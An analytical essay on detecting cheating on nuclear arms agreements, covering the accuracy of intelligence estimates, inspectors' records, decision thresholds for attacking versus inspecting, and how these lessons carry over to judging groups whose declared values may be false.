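In the 1950s analysts were far too ready to expect new nuclear powers. They would have been right more often, in 25 of the 43 cases, if they had always predicted restraint. They wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions at least twice each to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany, most of which were American allies. None of these mistakes was an accusation of cheating, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet exist.

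By the 1960s wrong predictions of restraint outnumbered wrong predictions of a move towards weapons by 13 to 8. Bollfrass also found that wrong predictions of restraint were more common, but by a much larger ratio of ten to one. Analysts had also become much less likely to suspect a country wrongly, while the share of real moves they missed had barely changed. If they had only become more reluctant to predict such moves, they would be expected to miss more of them. They therefore seem to have become better at distinguishing countries that would move towards weapons from those that would not.

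Miller thinks analysts learned from their early failures. Accuracy had already improved by 1960, before President Kennedy made the spread of nuclear weapons a higher priority. New spy satellites also don't explain the change well, because they concentrated on countries such as China, India and Israel, while much of the improvement was in assessments of Western Europe and Japan. The results were similar when Miller used another scholar's list of nuclear programmes, though overall accuracy fell from about 78 to 75 percent.

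The later score may still overstate analysts' skill, because the 199 judgements are not independent. Analysts assessed West Germany and Japan twenty times each over the whole period. Once they had understood that Japan was not seeking a bomb, they could earn another correct score by repeating the judgement in the next Estimate.

### The inspectors' record

Inspectors have missed many violations. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Baker says inspectors working under ordinary safeguards agreements did not detect relevant secret work in six of the seven. The exception was North Korea, where early inspections revealed that the government had processed more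 plutonium than it admitted.

The record at declared plants looks much better. Baker knows of no state that has tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. This could mean that inspections deter diversion, or that states prefer to cheat elsewhere. The stronger system that includes the Additional Protocol has no known major failure, but it has hardly been tested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued weapons while applying the Protocol, and it denies having sought weapons.

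Baker looked only for missed violations, so his study can't show how often inspectors accuse states falsely. The IAEA's practice suggests that formal false accusations are rare, because the agency tends to refer a state to the Security Council only when it has fairly clear evidence of a serious violation, and it often leaves questions open for years. Waiting for such evidence also makes it slow to act on real violations.

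These studies suggest that missed violations have been more common than false accusations in formal inspections, and probably also in American intelligence since about 1960. Broad forecasts of how many countries would get the bomb have usually been too high. None of the studies gives a ratio that can be applied to new cases.

### Mistakes that nobody counts

Historians can't count secret programmes that nobody has discovered, but Baker thinks few successful nuclear weapons programmes have stayed secret. He reasons that a government that wants to deter enemies or gain prestige has reason to reveal its weapons, and that new leaders may expose what earlier ones hid. His argument is weaker for programmes that ended before producing a bomb, because the officials who abandoned them may have had nothing to show off and good reason to keep quiet.

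False suspicions are also hard to count, because outsiders rarely get enough access to disprove them. The invasion of Iraq gave the Iraq Survey Group the control it needed to establish that the American judgements of 2002 were wrong. Without the invasion, people might still be arguing about whether Iraq had hidden its weapons. By contrast, a nuclear explosion may reveal a programme that outsiders had missed.

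Suppose that agencies missed ten secret programmes and wrongly suspected ten innocent states. If six of the missed programmes later came to light, but investigators could clear only two of the innocent states, historians would count three missed programmes for every wrongly suspected state, even though the two errors were equally common. If states hid their programmes better and investigators had better access to suspected states, the count could be misleading in the opposite direction.

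Some well-known events remain unresolved. Baker describes mixed evidence about whether a member of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed only underground tests, tested a nuclear weapon in 1979. Argentina's past intentions are still in dispute. An insider writing for the CIA about the accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates conceded that many of their judgements cannot be checked because the facts are not available.

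A warning can also look false because governments acted on it. In 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, "unless we are successful", as U.S. News quotes him. By then only six countries had openly tested a nuclear device. Kennedy was describing what might happen if policy failed, though writers often cite his remark as a failed prediction. Fear that India would build nuclear weapons was one of the main reasons the United States wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the treaty persuaded some countries not to build weapons, forecasts like Kennedy's helped prevent the outcome he feared.

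Secrecy also limits which judgements researchers can score. Britain has not released its assessments of Argentina since the Falklands War of 1982, and a West German study of India from 1972 remains closed. The most sensitive judgements may be missing from the archives, and nobody outside the agencies knows whether they were better or worse than the rest.

Intelligence agencies made a famous mistake in each direction on Iraq, but famous cases are a poor guide to how common either error is. Bollfrass points out that inquiries and journalists investigate disasters and seldom examine the years in which analysts correctly reported that nothing alarming was happening. The CIA essay on Estimates describes the same habit among senior officials, who tend to judge all the agencies' work by two or three predictions that mattered to them.

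## How much suspicion should it take to act?

A government that suspects another state of secretly building a bomb has to respond before anyone can prove the suspicion right or wrong. It can't decide what to do from how often governments have erred, because a missed violation and a false accusation rarely do equal harm. It may be justified in taking drastic action over a 10 percent chance of a disaster but not over a 60 percent chance of a nuisance.

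### Weighing the two errors

Suppose the government can only attack or do nothing. Let p be the probability that the state is cheating, F the cost of a false accusation, which here means attacking an honest state, and M the cost of a missed violation. The costs count only the harm from choosing wrongly, so attacking a cheating state costs nothing in this simple version. Attacking then has an average cost of (1 − p)F, and doing nothing has an average cost of pM. Attacking is cheaper when

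p > F/(F + M)

If F is 10 and M is 90, the threshold is 10/100, or 10 percent. A government that thinks a missed bomb programme is nine times as bad as a mistaken war should attack once it believes the chance that a programme exists is above 10 percent. Criminal courts treat convicting an innocent person as the worse error. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which implies a threshold for conviction of 10/11, or about 91 percent.

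A low threshold leads to many mistaken attacks. If a government attacked ten states that each had a true 10 percent chance of cheating, it would on average attack nine honest ones. Under the formula, this is acceptable because missing one programme counts as much as attacking nine honest states.

Governments usually have other choices, such as continued inspection. Suppose inspection carries a loss of 2, and catches or slows enough cheating to leave only a tenth of the loss from a missed violation. Its average loss is then 2 + 9p. This is lower than the average loss from doing nothing when p is above 2/81, or about 0.02. Attacking has a lower average loss than inspection only when p is above 8/19, or about 0.42.

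| Probability of cheating | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of inspection | Cost of attacking | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 2.1 | 9.9 | Nothing |
| 5% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 | Inspection |
| 20% | 18 | 3.8 | 8 | Inspection |
| 40% | 36 | 5.6 | 6 | Inspection |
| 60% | 54 | 7.4 | 4 | Attack |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure the real harms precisely. But adding inspection raises the threshold for attacking from 10 to 42 percent, even though a missed bomb would be just as terrible. The increase depends on how good the inspectors are. If inspection left half the harm of a missed violation instead of a tenth, the threshold would be only about 15 percent. A government's decision to attack can therefore depend as much on its opinion of the inspectors as on its opinion of the suspect.

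### The case for acting on little evidence

American intelligence agencies often assumed the worst about the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, they thought that underestimating the gravest threat could bring disaster and defeat, while overestimating it would bring only "over insurance". In the formula's terms, they took M to be enormous and F to be small.

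Their estimates were sometimes far too high. Between 1955 and 1957 they projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers. In December 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite, they estimated that it could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four by then. Garthoff blames poor information as well as worst-case assumptions, and he also lists underestimates from the same decade, including one of Soviet ground forces.

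Excess insurance could also increase the Soviet threat. According to Garthoff, the agencies almost never considered that Soviet forces might be partly a response to American ones. If the United States built more missiles because it overestimated the Soviet force, and the Soviet Union built more in reply, the overestimate would have contributed to the Soviet buildup.

Worst-case estimates can also lead officials to allow twice for the danger of missing a programme. Suppose an official can only attack or do nothing, and has set a threshold of 10 percent for attacking. That threshold already reflects how terrible a missed programme would be. If analysts think the chance of cheating is 5 percent but report 15 percent to be safe, the official will attack, with an average loss of 9.5 instead of the 4.5 from doing nothing. Analysts should therefore report what they think is likely and let officials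 account for caution when they set the threshold. Garthoff similarly argues that it was for policymakers to choose whether to prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, but that nobody put the choice to them directly.

The Yale political scientists Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?* that a rational government could have chosen to invade Iraq in 2003. They describe the invasion as a preventive war, which a state starts to keep a rival from becoming stronger. In their theory, such wars would not happen if governments could see everything, because a state would not start a weapons programme if it knew its rival would notice at once and attack. War becomes possible when the rival might not notice the programme until it is too late.

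They predict that war becomes more likely as a government grows less confident of noticing a programme in time, and as the damage from a rival's new weapons grows relative to the expected losses from war. They argue that the attacks of September 2001 affected both factors. American leaders lost trust in their agencies' ability to warn them and began to fear that Iraq might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists.

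The same reasoning helps explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea could have done terrible damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, so a war there would probably have done them much more harm. Debs and Monteiro also think a North Korean bomb would have changed less than an Iraqi one, because Washington already had few good military options against North Korea.

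They call the invasion the model application of the "one percent doctrine", attributed to Vice President Cheney, under which the United States must treat some unlikely but catastrophic dangers as if they were certain. The formula gives a threshold of 1 percent only if a missed violation is 99 times as harmful as a false accusation. Someone might believe that about a nuclear weapon in a terrorist's hands. But war also carries unlikely but catastrophic dangers, such as the country's collapse or a wider conflict. A government that treated those as certain would have a strong reason not to go to war.

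### The case against

In a reply to Debs and Monteiro, the political scientist David Lake agreed with much of their account but doubted that uncertainty had driven the decision to go to war. He thought almost everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons. If so, officials could have justified the war even under a high threshold for action, and their mistake was overconfidence.

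Debs and Monteiro answered that officials were not certain Iraq was rearming, but could not rule it out and doubted that they would find out in time. If Lake is right, a more careful intelligence estimate might have prevented the war by lowering officials' confidence. If Debs and Monteiro are right, and officials would have gone to war at a 5 percent probability, better analysis would have helped only by bringing the estimate below that. The officials' public statements can't show which account is right, since officials trying to persuade voters have a reason to sound certain whether or not they are.

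Lake also argues that the administration judged success by whether Saddam Hussein fell, and failed to consider the anarchy that followed or what it would cost to govern the country. Leaving out such harms can make the threshold for attacking much too low. If the true harm from attacking an honest state is 40 instead of 10, the threshold with only two choices rises from 10 to 31 percent. With inspection available, it rises from 42 to 78 percent.

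His objection is convincing, and Debs and Monteiro do little to rebut it. Their theory explains what a government will do given the losses and expense it expects, so it can describe a decision based on bad estimates without defending it. They regret the war and insist that explaining it does not justify it. They also point out that American military superiority and fear of an Iraqi bomb made war both more attractive and more likely to be a mistake, because a government that expects an easy victory will act on weaker evidence.

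War may also fail to remove the danger when the accusation is true. In 2013 Debs and Monteiro opposed attacking Iran because important sites were deep underground or near cities. They thought a limited strike was very unlikely to end the nuclear programme and might intensify it. If an attack on a cheating state still leaves half the harm of a missed violation, then with the illustrative numbers the harm from attacking a state that is certainly cheating is 45, compared with 11 from inspecting it. Inspection is the best choice at every probability of cheating above about 2 percent, so even proof of cheating would not make attacking the best choice.

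The inspectors would still need to be able to work. They have since lost most of their access in Iran because of American and Israeli attacks. If an attack shuts inspectors out but leaves part of a programme intact, the attacker may face the original problem again with less information.

An attack also affects how other governments judge the value of disarming. The United States invaded Iraq even though Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but did not attack North Korea, which kept its weapons programme. Other governments could reasonably conclude that the ability to hurt an attacker protects them better than honesty does. Nobody has reliably measured this effect, because governments seldom admit why they want weapons.

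Attacking an honest state gives other states less reason to stay honest, as does punishing a state over a false alarm. A false accusation can therefore lead other states to commit real violations, and a government that counts only the damage to the country it attacks will act on too little suspicion.

The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* takes a similar view of American policy as a whole, arguing that the remedies for nuclear proliferation have at times looked worse than the threat. It concedes that these policies may have prevented a nuclear tragedy. That is hard to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

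### Why an honest state may refuse inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why an honest state might not want inspections, even though they do far less harm than war. Inspectors who check for banned weapons also learn things such as where the guards stand or how poorly an army is equipped, and a rival could use that knowledge in an attack.

Their model has two states, one that might arm and another that wants to check. For an agreement that relies on inspection to work, inspectors must see enough to make secret arming too risky (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the checking state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement (the security requirement). Suppose deterring cheating takes a 60 percent chance of detection, but any inspection system with more than a 40 percent chance would also show a rival how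 to kill the ruler. Then no level of inspection meets both requirements, even if the ruler has no wish to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible both for concealing banned weapons work and for protecting Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his bodyguards. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time. The CIA placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces or the security office. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

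This is good evidence that fear for the regime's security was a major reason for the obstruction. Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without this fear Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. That seems too strong. Iraq was still hiding a biological weapons site until the mid-1990s, and it withheld old missile records because they would have exposed earlier lies.

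Britain had a similar fear between the world wars, although it was hiding weakness. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how low some stocks of war material had fallen. British officials also worried that if France learned how unprepared Britain was, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Governments did agree to limit large warships, partly because spies and newspapers could observe the shipyards, so no inspectors had to enter.

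Better procedures can sometimes satisfy both requirements. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on medium-range missiles. American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections by the Soviets in American factories. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of permitted ones. They signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. The United States knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the inspections good enough to deter serious cheating.

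An outside inspectorate could in principle avoid the conflict by reporting only whether a state is complying. But the state has to trust the inspectors to keep everything else secret, and the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq gave other governments a reason to doubt that they would.

Refusing inspections for security reasons can lead to war even if nobody takes the refusal as a sign of guilt. In the worked example, a government that puts the chance of cheating at 20 percent should inspect, which gives it an expected loss of 3.8. If the state refuses, the government should attack, because its expected loss is 8 if it attacks and 18 if it does nothing. Its estimate is still 20 percent, but the threshold for attacking has fallen from 42 to 10 percent. Both sides would do better to accept weaker inspections. An arrangement that kept inspectors out of palaces and left 30 percent of the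 loss from a missed violation would give the government an expected loss of 7.4, slightly less than war.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitor may miss cheating but never sees signs of cheating where there is none. An honest state in the model therefore worries only about its secrets, but a real one may also keep inspectors out for fear that they will misread something innocent.

### After detection

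The value of inspection also depends on what governments do with the results. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem when most of the debate was about how to catch violators. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains from cheating. He returned to the problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

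*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's answers. Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would be hard to sustain and would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. Military responses could be restorative, bringing back the balance that would have existed without the agreement, or punitive, leaving the violator worse off than before.

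Restoring the balance after a violation is a weak deterrent, because a state caught cheating loses only the advantage it hoped to gain. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If a state risks nothing more than that advantage, even a 99 percent chance of detection gives it no reason to be honest. Iklé thought governments must be ready to spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race to make a threat of punishment believable.

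The same problem affects the choice between inspection and war. The worked example assumed that inspection would remove nine-tenths of the missed-violation cost. That can happen only if someone stops the cheating that inspectors find, or if the state doesn't cheat because it expects to be stopped. If nobody would act on a report and the state knows it, inspection costs 2 and prevents nothing, which is worse than not inspecting. Advocates of continued inspection therefore need an answer to Iklé's question as much as advocates of an agreement do.

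By 2001, according to Roberts, governments had more ways to respond to violations, including specialised treaty bodies and the UN Security Council, but they still had trouble agreeing to use them. A violation often threatens only a few members of a treaty, so the others may not want to take on the burden of punishing it. East Asian governments, for example, had shown little interest in Iraq's violations.

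Doubtful accusations make agreement harder still. In the 1980s the United States failed to convince others that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. In 1998 it bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan and apparently failed to persuade critics that the factory had been involved in weapons work. Roberts says that many friendly governments had come to regard American evidence as unreliable, though he adds that some may have found it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it. If an accusation proves false, or merely unconvincing, a later true one may get less support, which should also be counted among the harms of a false accusation.

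### How good are the probabilities?

A threshold for action is less useful if officials misjudge the probability they compare with it. Friedman tested how well officials judge probabilities by surveying 1,894 of them from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four defence colleges and schools in North America and Europe, and about three-quarters were serving military officers. In 19 sessions between 2015 and 2023, they made 63,130 judgements about whether statements were true.

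Most of the statements concerned facts that the researcher could check immediately, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, while others were predictions. Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

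Friedman scored each official by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. A lower score is better, and someone who always answered 50 percent would score 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 percent did worse than 0.250. The officials did have some knowledge, since statements they thought more likely were true more often. But their overconfidence cancelled the benefit of that knowledge, and 96 percent would have scored better by being less certain about every answer.

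They also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they were shown was true. On some questions, half the officials saw one claim and half saw its opposite, so one group might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers should have added up to about 100 percent, but they came to 110. These results suggest that analysts could reduce the bias by assessing rival explanations together. Friedman gives the example of Iraq's aluminium tubes. Analysts who compare the chances that the tubes were for centrifuges, rockets or something else are less likely to favour the use they happened to be asked about.

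The survey measured quick intuitions, and a government deciding on war would normally take more care. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which Friedman cites, found that the analysts were not confident enough. Friedman replies that first impressions influence later deliberation, and that leaders sometimes rely on intuition even for major decisions. Officials were also overconfident when they expressed their certainty in words. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time.

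Officials who first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who had not (lower is better). The trained group still did worse than someone answering 50 percent every time.

How much overconfidence matters depends on the threshold for attacking. Suppose an official is 90 percent sure that a state is cheating, but such judgements are right only 57 percent of the time. If the threshold is 42 percent, the official should still prefer to attack after correcting the estimate. If a realistic view of the harm war does puts the threshold at 78 percent, the correction changes the choice from war to inspection. Overconfidence can also make officials dismiss a real danger. In the survey, statements that officials gave only a 10 percent chance of being true turned out to be true about a third of the time.

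However, officials can't simply convert every 90 into 57 and every 10 into 32. Those figures depend partly on how many of the survey's statements were true, and secret bomb programmes are rare. A confident accusation could therefore need a larger correction than in the survey, and a confident dismissal could need a smaller one.

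## What carries over to judging groups by the values they declare?

Groups with rival values often have to share power, land or money, and each may doubt what the others say they want. Philosophers have asked how people who disagree about right and wrong can still make deals, and when a society may restrict a group whose aims threaten everyone else.

### Deals between people who disagree

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines the term as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In the main example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about the poor. She agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a fairly small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better. Direct opponents can trade too. Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to opposite sides of a fight over gun control, where the gifts would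 roughly cancel out. Both would rather the $2,000 went to Oxfam, which they both support.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) applies the idea to the distant future. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, while a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible anywhere in the universe. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy within reach, each would get nearly everything it wanted. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a bargain between deep ecologists and animal welfarists. If each side had an even chance of winning a fight outright, a compromise that gave each, say, 70 percent of what it wanted would usually be better for both than fighting.

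Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust that such deals need. Factual trust is confidence that the other party is keeping its side of the deal. Paul, for example, could secretly eat bacon. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would have acted differently without the deal. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway.

Ord has practical answers to the problem of factual trust. The parties can ask for receipts and call off the deal if they don't get them, or put money in escrow with a third party, who withholds it from anyone who cheats. A large enough deposit works even if cheating is hard to detect. If a party would gain $1,000 by cheating and has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, a deposit above $9,000 means that cheating loses money on average. He thinks contract law can't create counterfactual trust, because even Paul can't be sure what he would have done.

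A party's declared morality also affects how far others can trust it. Ord notes that someone who thinks lying is always wrong makes a good trading partner. Someone who judges acts only by their results may think it right to break a deal that nobody can enforce. But anyone can claim to think lying is wrong.

People can also misstate their values for profit. Ord suggests that a man who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. *Lying in negotiations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that bargaining rules that allow larger gains from trade are also easier for liars to exploit. For example, a group that doesn't care about a public monument could claim to find it offensive, then drop the objection in return for a seat on the school board. A rule that ignored how strongly each side claimed to care would prevent this, but it would also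 prevent many useful trades.

A more dangerous claimant would use its share against everyone else. In Forethought's example, Alice knows that Bob cares about animals, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. If bad outcomes outweigh good ones, as some moral views hold, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. People who fear this may want an exclusion test, which denies claimants a share because of the values that judges believe they hold.

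### When may a group be shut out?

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) considers a religious sect that would suppress other faiths if it could. He argues that the sect has no right to complain if others treat it the same way, because a complaint has to appeal to a principle that both sides accept. That alone doesn't permit others to suppress the sect, since any citizen may object when the state denies someone equal liberty without sufficient reason. Tolerant citizens may restrict the sect only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and free institutions are in danger.

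Rawls sets a high standard for such a belief. Rousseau had argued that people can't live in peace with neighbours they think damned, so the state should not tolerate religions that teach there is no salvation outside the church. Rawls replies that experience did not confirm this, and that a psychological argument, however plausible, is not enough to justify abandoning toleration. He also expects a sect that benefits from free institutions to come to support them, unless it starts out too strong or grows too fast. He offers no rule for that exception, which he calls a practical dilemma that philosophy alone cannot resolve.

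Rawls does not discuss how others would know that his intolerant sect was intolerant if it hid this. Turkey's Constitutional Court had to decide such a case in 1998, when it dissolved Refah, the Welfare Party, for activities against secularism. Refah had recently led a coalition government. Neither its constitution nor its coalition programme proposed anything undemocratic, so the case depended on what its leaders and members had said and done. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the dissolution in *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003), after a smaller panel of its judges had split four to three in 2001.

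The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that a party may hide its real aims until it takes power, as some had done. Courts should therefore compare a party's programme with its leaders' actions and the positions they defend. They should also ask whether the danger is imminent, and whether those actions and speeches represent the party as a whole.

The comparison between moral trade and arms control is an inference, based on the need in both to act on declared aims that may be false. Ord does not make this comparison, nor does Rawls in his discussion of intolerant sects or Forethought in its account of moral trade.

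### How many innocent claimants would a test exclude?

In an invented example, 1,000 claimants ask for a share. Fifty have abhorrent aims and lie about them, and the other 950 are innocent. A test identifies 90 percent of the deceivers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the innocent claimants. Judges who rely on it exclude 45 deceivers and 95 innocent claimants, so 68 percent of those they exclude are innocent. The test is wrong about only a tenth of each group, but there are nineteen times as many innocent claimants as deceivers.

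A deceiver is nine times as likely as an innocent claimant to be flagged. A flag therefore raises the chance that a claimant is a deceiver from 5 percent to 32 percent, which is well short of proof.

Judges could require a second, equally accurate test to agree before they exclude anyone. This helps less if the two tests make the same mistakes. The last row of the table assumes that both tests rely largely on the same hostile informants, so the second flags 70 percent of the innocent claimants that the first wrongly flagged and 95 percent of the deceivers that the first identified.

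| Procedure | Deceivers excluded | Deceivers let in | Innocent claimants excluded | Innocent share of those excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 45 | 5 | 95 | 68% |
| Two independent tests must agree | About 40 | About 10 | About 10 | 19% |
| Two tests with shared errors must agree | About 43 | About 7 | About 67 | 61% |

Requiring a second independent test spares about 85 innocent claimants and admits about five more deceivers. The unrounded figures give nineteen innocent claimants spared for each extra deceiver admitted, so the second test is worth adding unless admitting a deceiver does more than nineteen times as much harm as wrongly excluding an innocent claimant. If the two tests share errors, most of this benefit disappears. Intelligence agencies had this problem before the Iraq war because they shared unnamed sources.

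The results also depend on how common deception is, which judges rarely know. If only five of the 1,000 claimants were deceivers, about 96 percent of the claimants the single test excluded would be innocent. If 300 were, the figure would be about 21 percent. The same flag from the same test could therefore be almost certainly wrong in one group and probably right in another.

### What a claimant wants and what it could do

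The record on Iraq and other states suggests five ways to better judge groups that declare their values. One is to assess what a group does and can do separately from what it wants. In 2002, American analysts were roughly right that Saddam Hussein still wanted banned weapons but wrong that he had them.

Suppose a judge is 60 percent sure that a group would silence its rivals if it could, and thinks the group has a 5 percent chance of becoming strong enough. The chance that the group will silence them is then at most 3 percent. If horror at the group's aims leads the judge to raise the second estimate to 50 percent, that limit rises to 30 percent, although the judge has learned nothing about the group's strength.

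The European judges did consider Refah's strength separately. It had won about 22 percent of the vote and 158 of 450 seats in the 1995 general election, and about 35 percent of the vote in local elections a year later. A poll in January 1997 put its support at 38 percent and predicted that it might reach 67 percent in an election about four years later. The judges concluded that Refah had a real chance of governing without a coalition partner to restrain it. The election results are better evidence for this than the 67 percent forecast, and the judges acknowledged that some polls are unreliable.

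In a democracy, however, votes also entitle a party to power, so a judge who counts strength against a group will be hardest on the groups with the best claim to a share. Strength should therefore count against a group only when there is good separate evidence that its aims are dangerous. That evidence should come from conduct, as Rawls's reply to Rousseau implies, and not only from a theory about how people with certain beliefs will behave.

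### Saying in advance what would clear a claimant

Before the Iraq war, analysts wanted proof that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and read its denials as cover stories. People judging a group by its declared values can guard against this error by writing down, before they investigate, what evidence would reduce their suspicion and by how much.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a group is lying, and plans to read its internal letters. The judge expects to find a hostile letter in half of lying groups and in 5 percent of honest ones. Finding one should raise the estimate to about 71 percent, and finding none should lower it to about 12 percent. If a judge can't name any result that would lower suspicion, no result can justify raising it, because the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero.

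The Refah party was dissolved under an unclear standard that changed during its case. Under Turkish law, a party counted as a centre of unconstitutional activities only if courts had convicted its members of crimes. On 9 January 1998 the Constitutional Court struck down a provision behind that requirement, and a week later it dissolved the party. The judges had a reason for the change, since activities against secularism were no longer crimes and so could not count against a party under the old requirement.

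Refah also complained that prosecutors had never warned it about the members whose remarks they objected to. It said it had since expelled three members of parliament, while the prosecutor cited its earlier failure to discipline anyone as evidence against it. If the authorities had said beforehand which remarks required action and how soon, Refah's response would have been much better evidence of what its leaders wanted.

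A deceiver who knows the standard can try to meet it, just as Iraqi workers built a clean replica of a nuclear laboratory for inspectors to find. Judges can reduce this risk by leaving a sealed copy of some criteria with a third party. They can also base their judgment on conduct that is hard to fake, such as opening records and sites, which helped South Africa show it had disarmed.

### Secrecy and awkward behaviour

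A group that is honest about its values may still behave suspiciously. A group with a history of persecution may hide its membership list, and a new movement may contradict itself because its members haven't agreed on what they want.

Suppose 60 percent of deceivers and 40 percent of innocent groups hold closed meetings. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so learning that a group's meetings are closed should raise the chance that it is deceiving from 5 percent to only about 7 percent. Judges who excluded all such groups from the 1,000 claimants would turn away 30 deceivers and 380 innocent groups. Secrecy can be a good reason to ask more questions, especially when asking is easy, but on these figures it is far too weak a reason to exclude a group.

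Reassuring statements are also weak evidence. Forethought notes that people have strong reasons to express conventional moral views, because unusual ones attract disapproval and make it harder to cooperate or trade with others. The Mormon Church, for example, endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation against the practice.

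An outsider could reasonably have doubted a revelation that came so conveniently. But most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so the declaration came to match what members believed, whatever Woodruff's motives were. This gives some support to Rawls's hope that groups adapt to the institutions they live under, although he was thinking of groups won over by the freedom they are given, and the Mormons changed under government pressure.

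### Room to admit a lie

Iraq's leaders faced the cheater's dilemma, because admitting old lies made outsiders trust them less. People who judge groups by their declared values create the same dilemma if they exclude a group for any past lie.

Suppose a group has hidden an old alliance with a violent faction. If it says nothing, there is a 30 percent chance that judges will find out and take away its whole share. Silence therefore leaves it with 70 percent of its share on average, so it gains by confessing only if the judges would let it keep more than that. If judges are worse at discovering lies, they have to let groups that confess keep more of their share to make confessing worthwhile.

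Forgiveness also makes lying less risky. If the judges let a group keep 75 percent even when it confesses only after they have caught it, a group that stays silent will keep 92.5 percent of the share on average. It then does better to wait until it is caught before confessing, as Iraq usually did. Judges should offer the lighter penalty only to groups that confess before discovery. This is difficult because a group may confess just after learning that someone is about to expose it.

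Confession is harder when a group's present aims are the problem. A group that admits to abhorrent aims loses its share under an exclusion test, so it has a strong reason to lie. Rawls's rule gives an intolerant group less reason to lie, because the group can be open about its intolerance and keep its liberty as long as it does not endanger others.

An exclusion test can therefore increase the number of deceivers. Suppose that 50 groups beyond the original 1,000 claimants hold abhorrent aims and would say so openly if there were no penalty. Once they know about the test, they lie. The test catches about 45 of them, but the other five get a share, and nobody has the warning they would have given by stating their aims openly.

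### Limited shares

A government that suspects another state can often inspect it instead of choosing between war and doing nothing. A similar middle option for claimants is a limited share that is monitored and can be revised. Victoria and Paul have such an arrangement, since either can end it at any time and they ask each other once a year how it is going. A coalition could give a new partner one ministry, publish the ministry's spending and review the arrangement every year.

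Limits reduce what honest claimants receive. If judges gave each of the 1,000 claimants 90 percent of a full share, the 950 innocent ones would lose a combined 95 shares. The total loss is the same when the single test excludes 95 of them, but with limits no innocent claimant loses everything, and judges can restore the missing tenth later.

But deceivers would hold the equivalent of 45 full shares, compared with five under the single test. Limits of this size would protect others only if a deceiver needed more than its reduced share to do serious harm, or if monitors caught the deceiver in time.

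Regular reviews help against deceivers who start preparing early. If each yearly review has an independent 30 percent chance of exposing such preparations, four reviews will expose about 76 percent of them. But a deceiver that does nothing suspicious until it is strong enough will pass every review. A cap on the size of the share protects better against this kind of deceiver, because it limits what the group can do whatever it intends.

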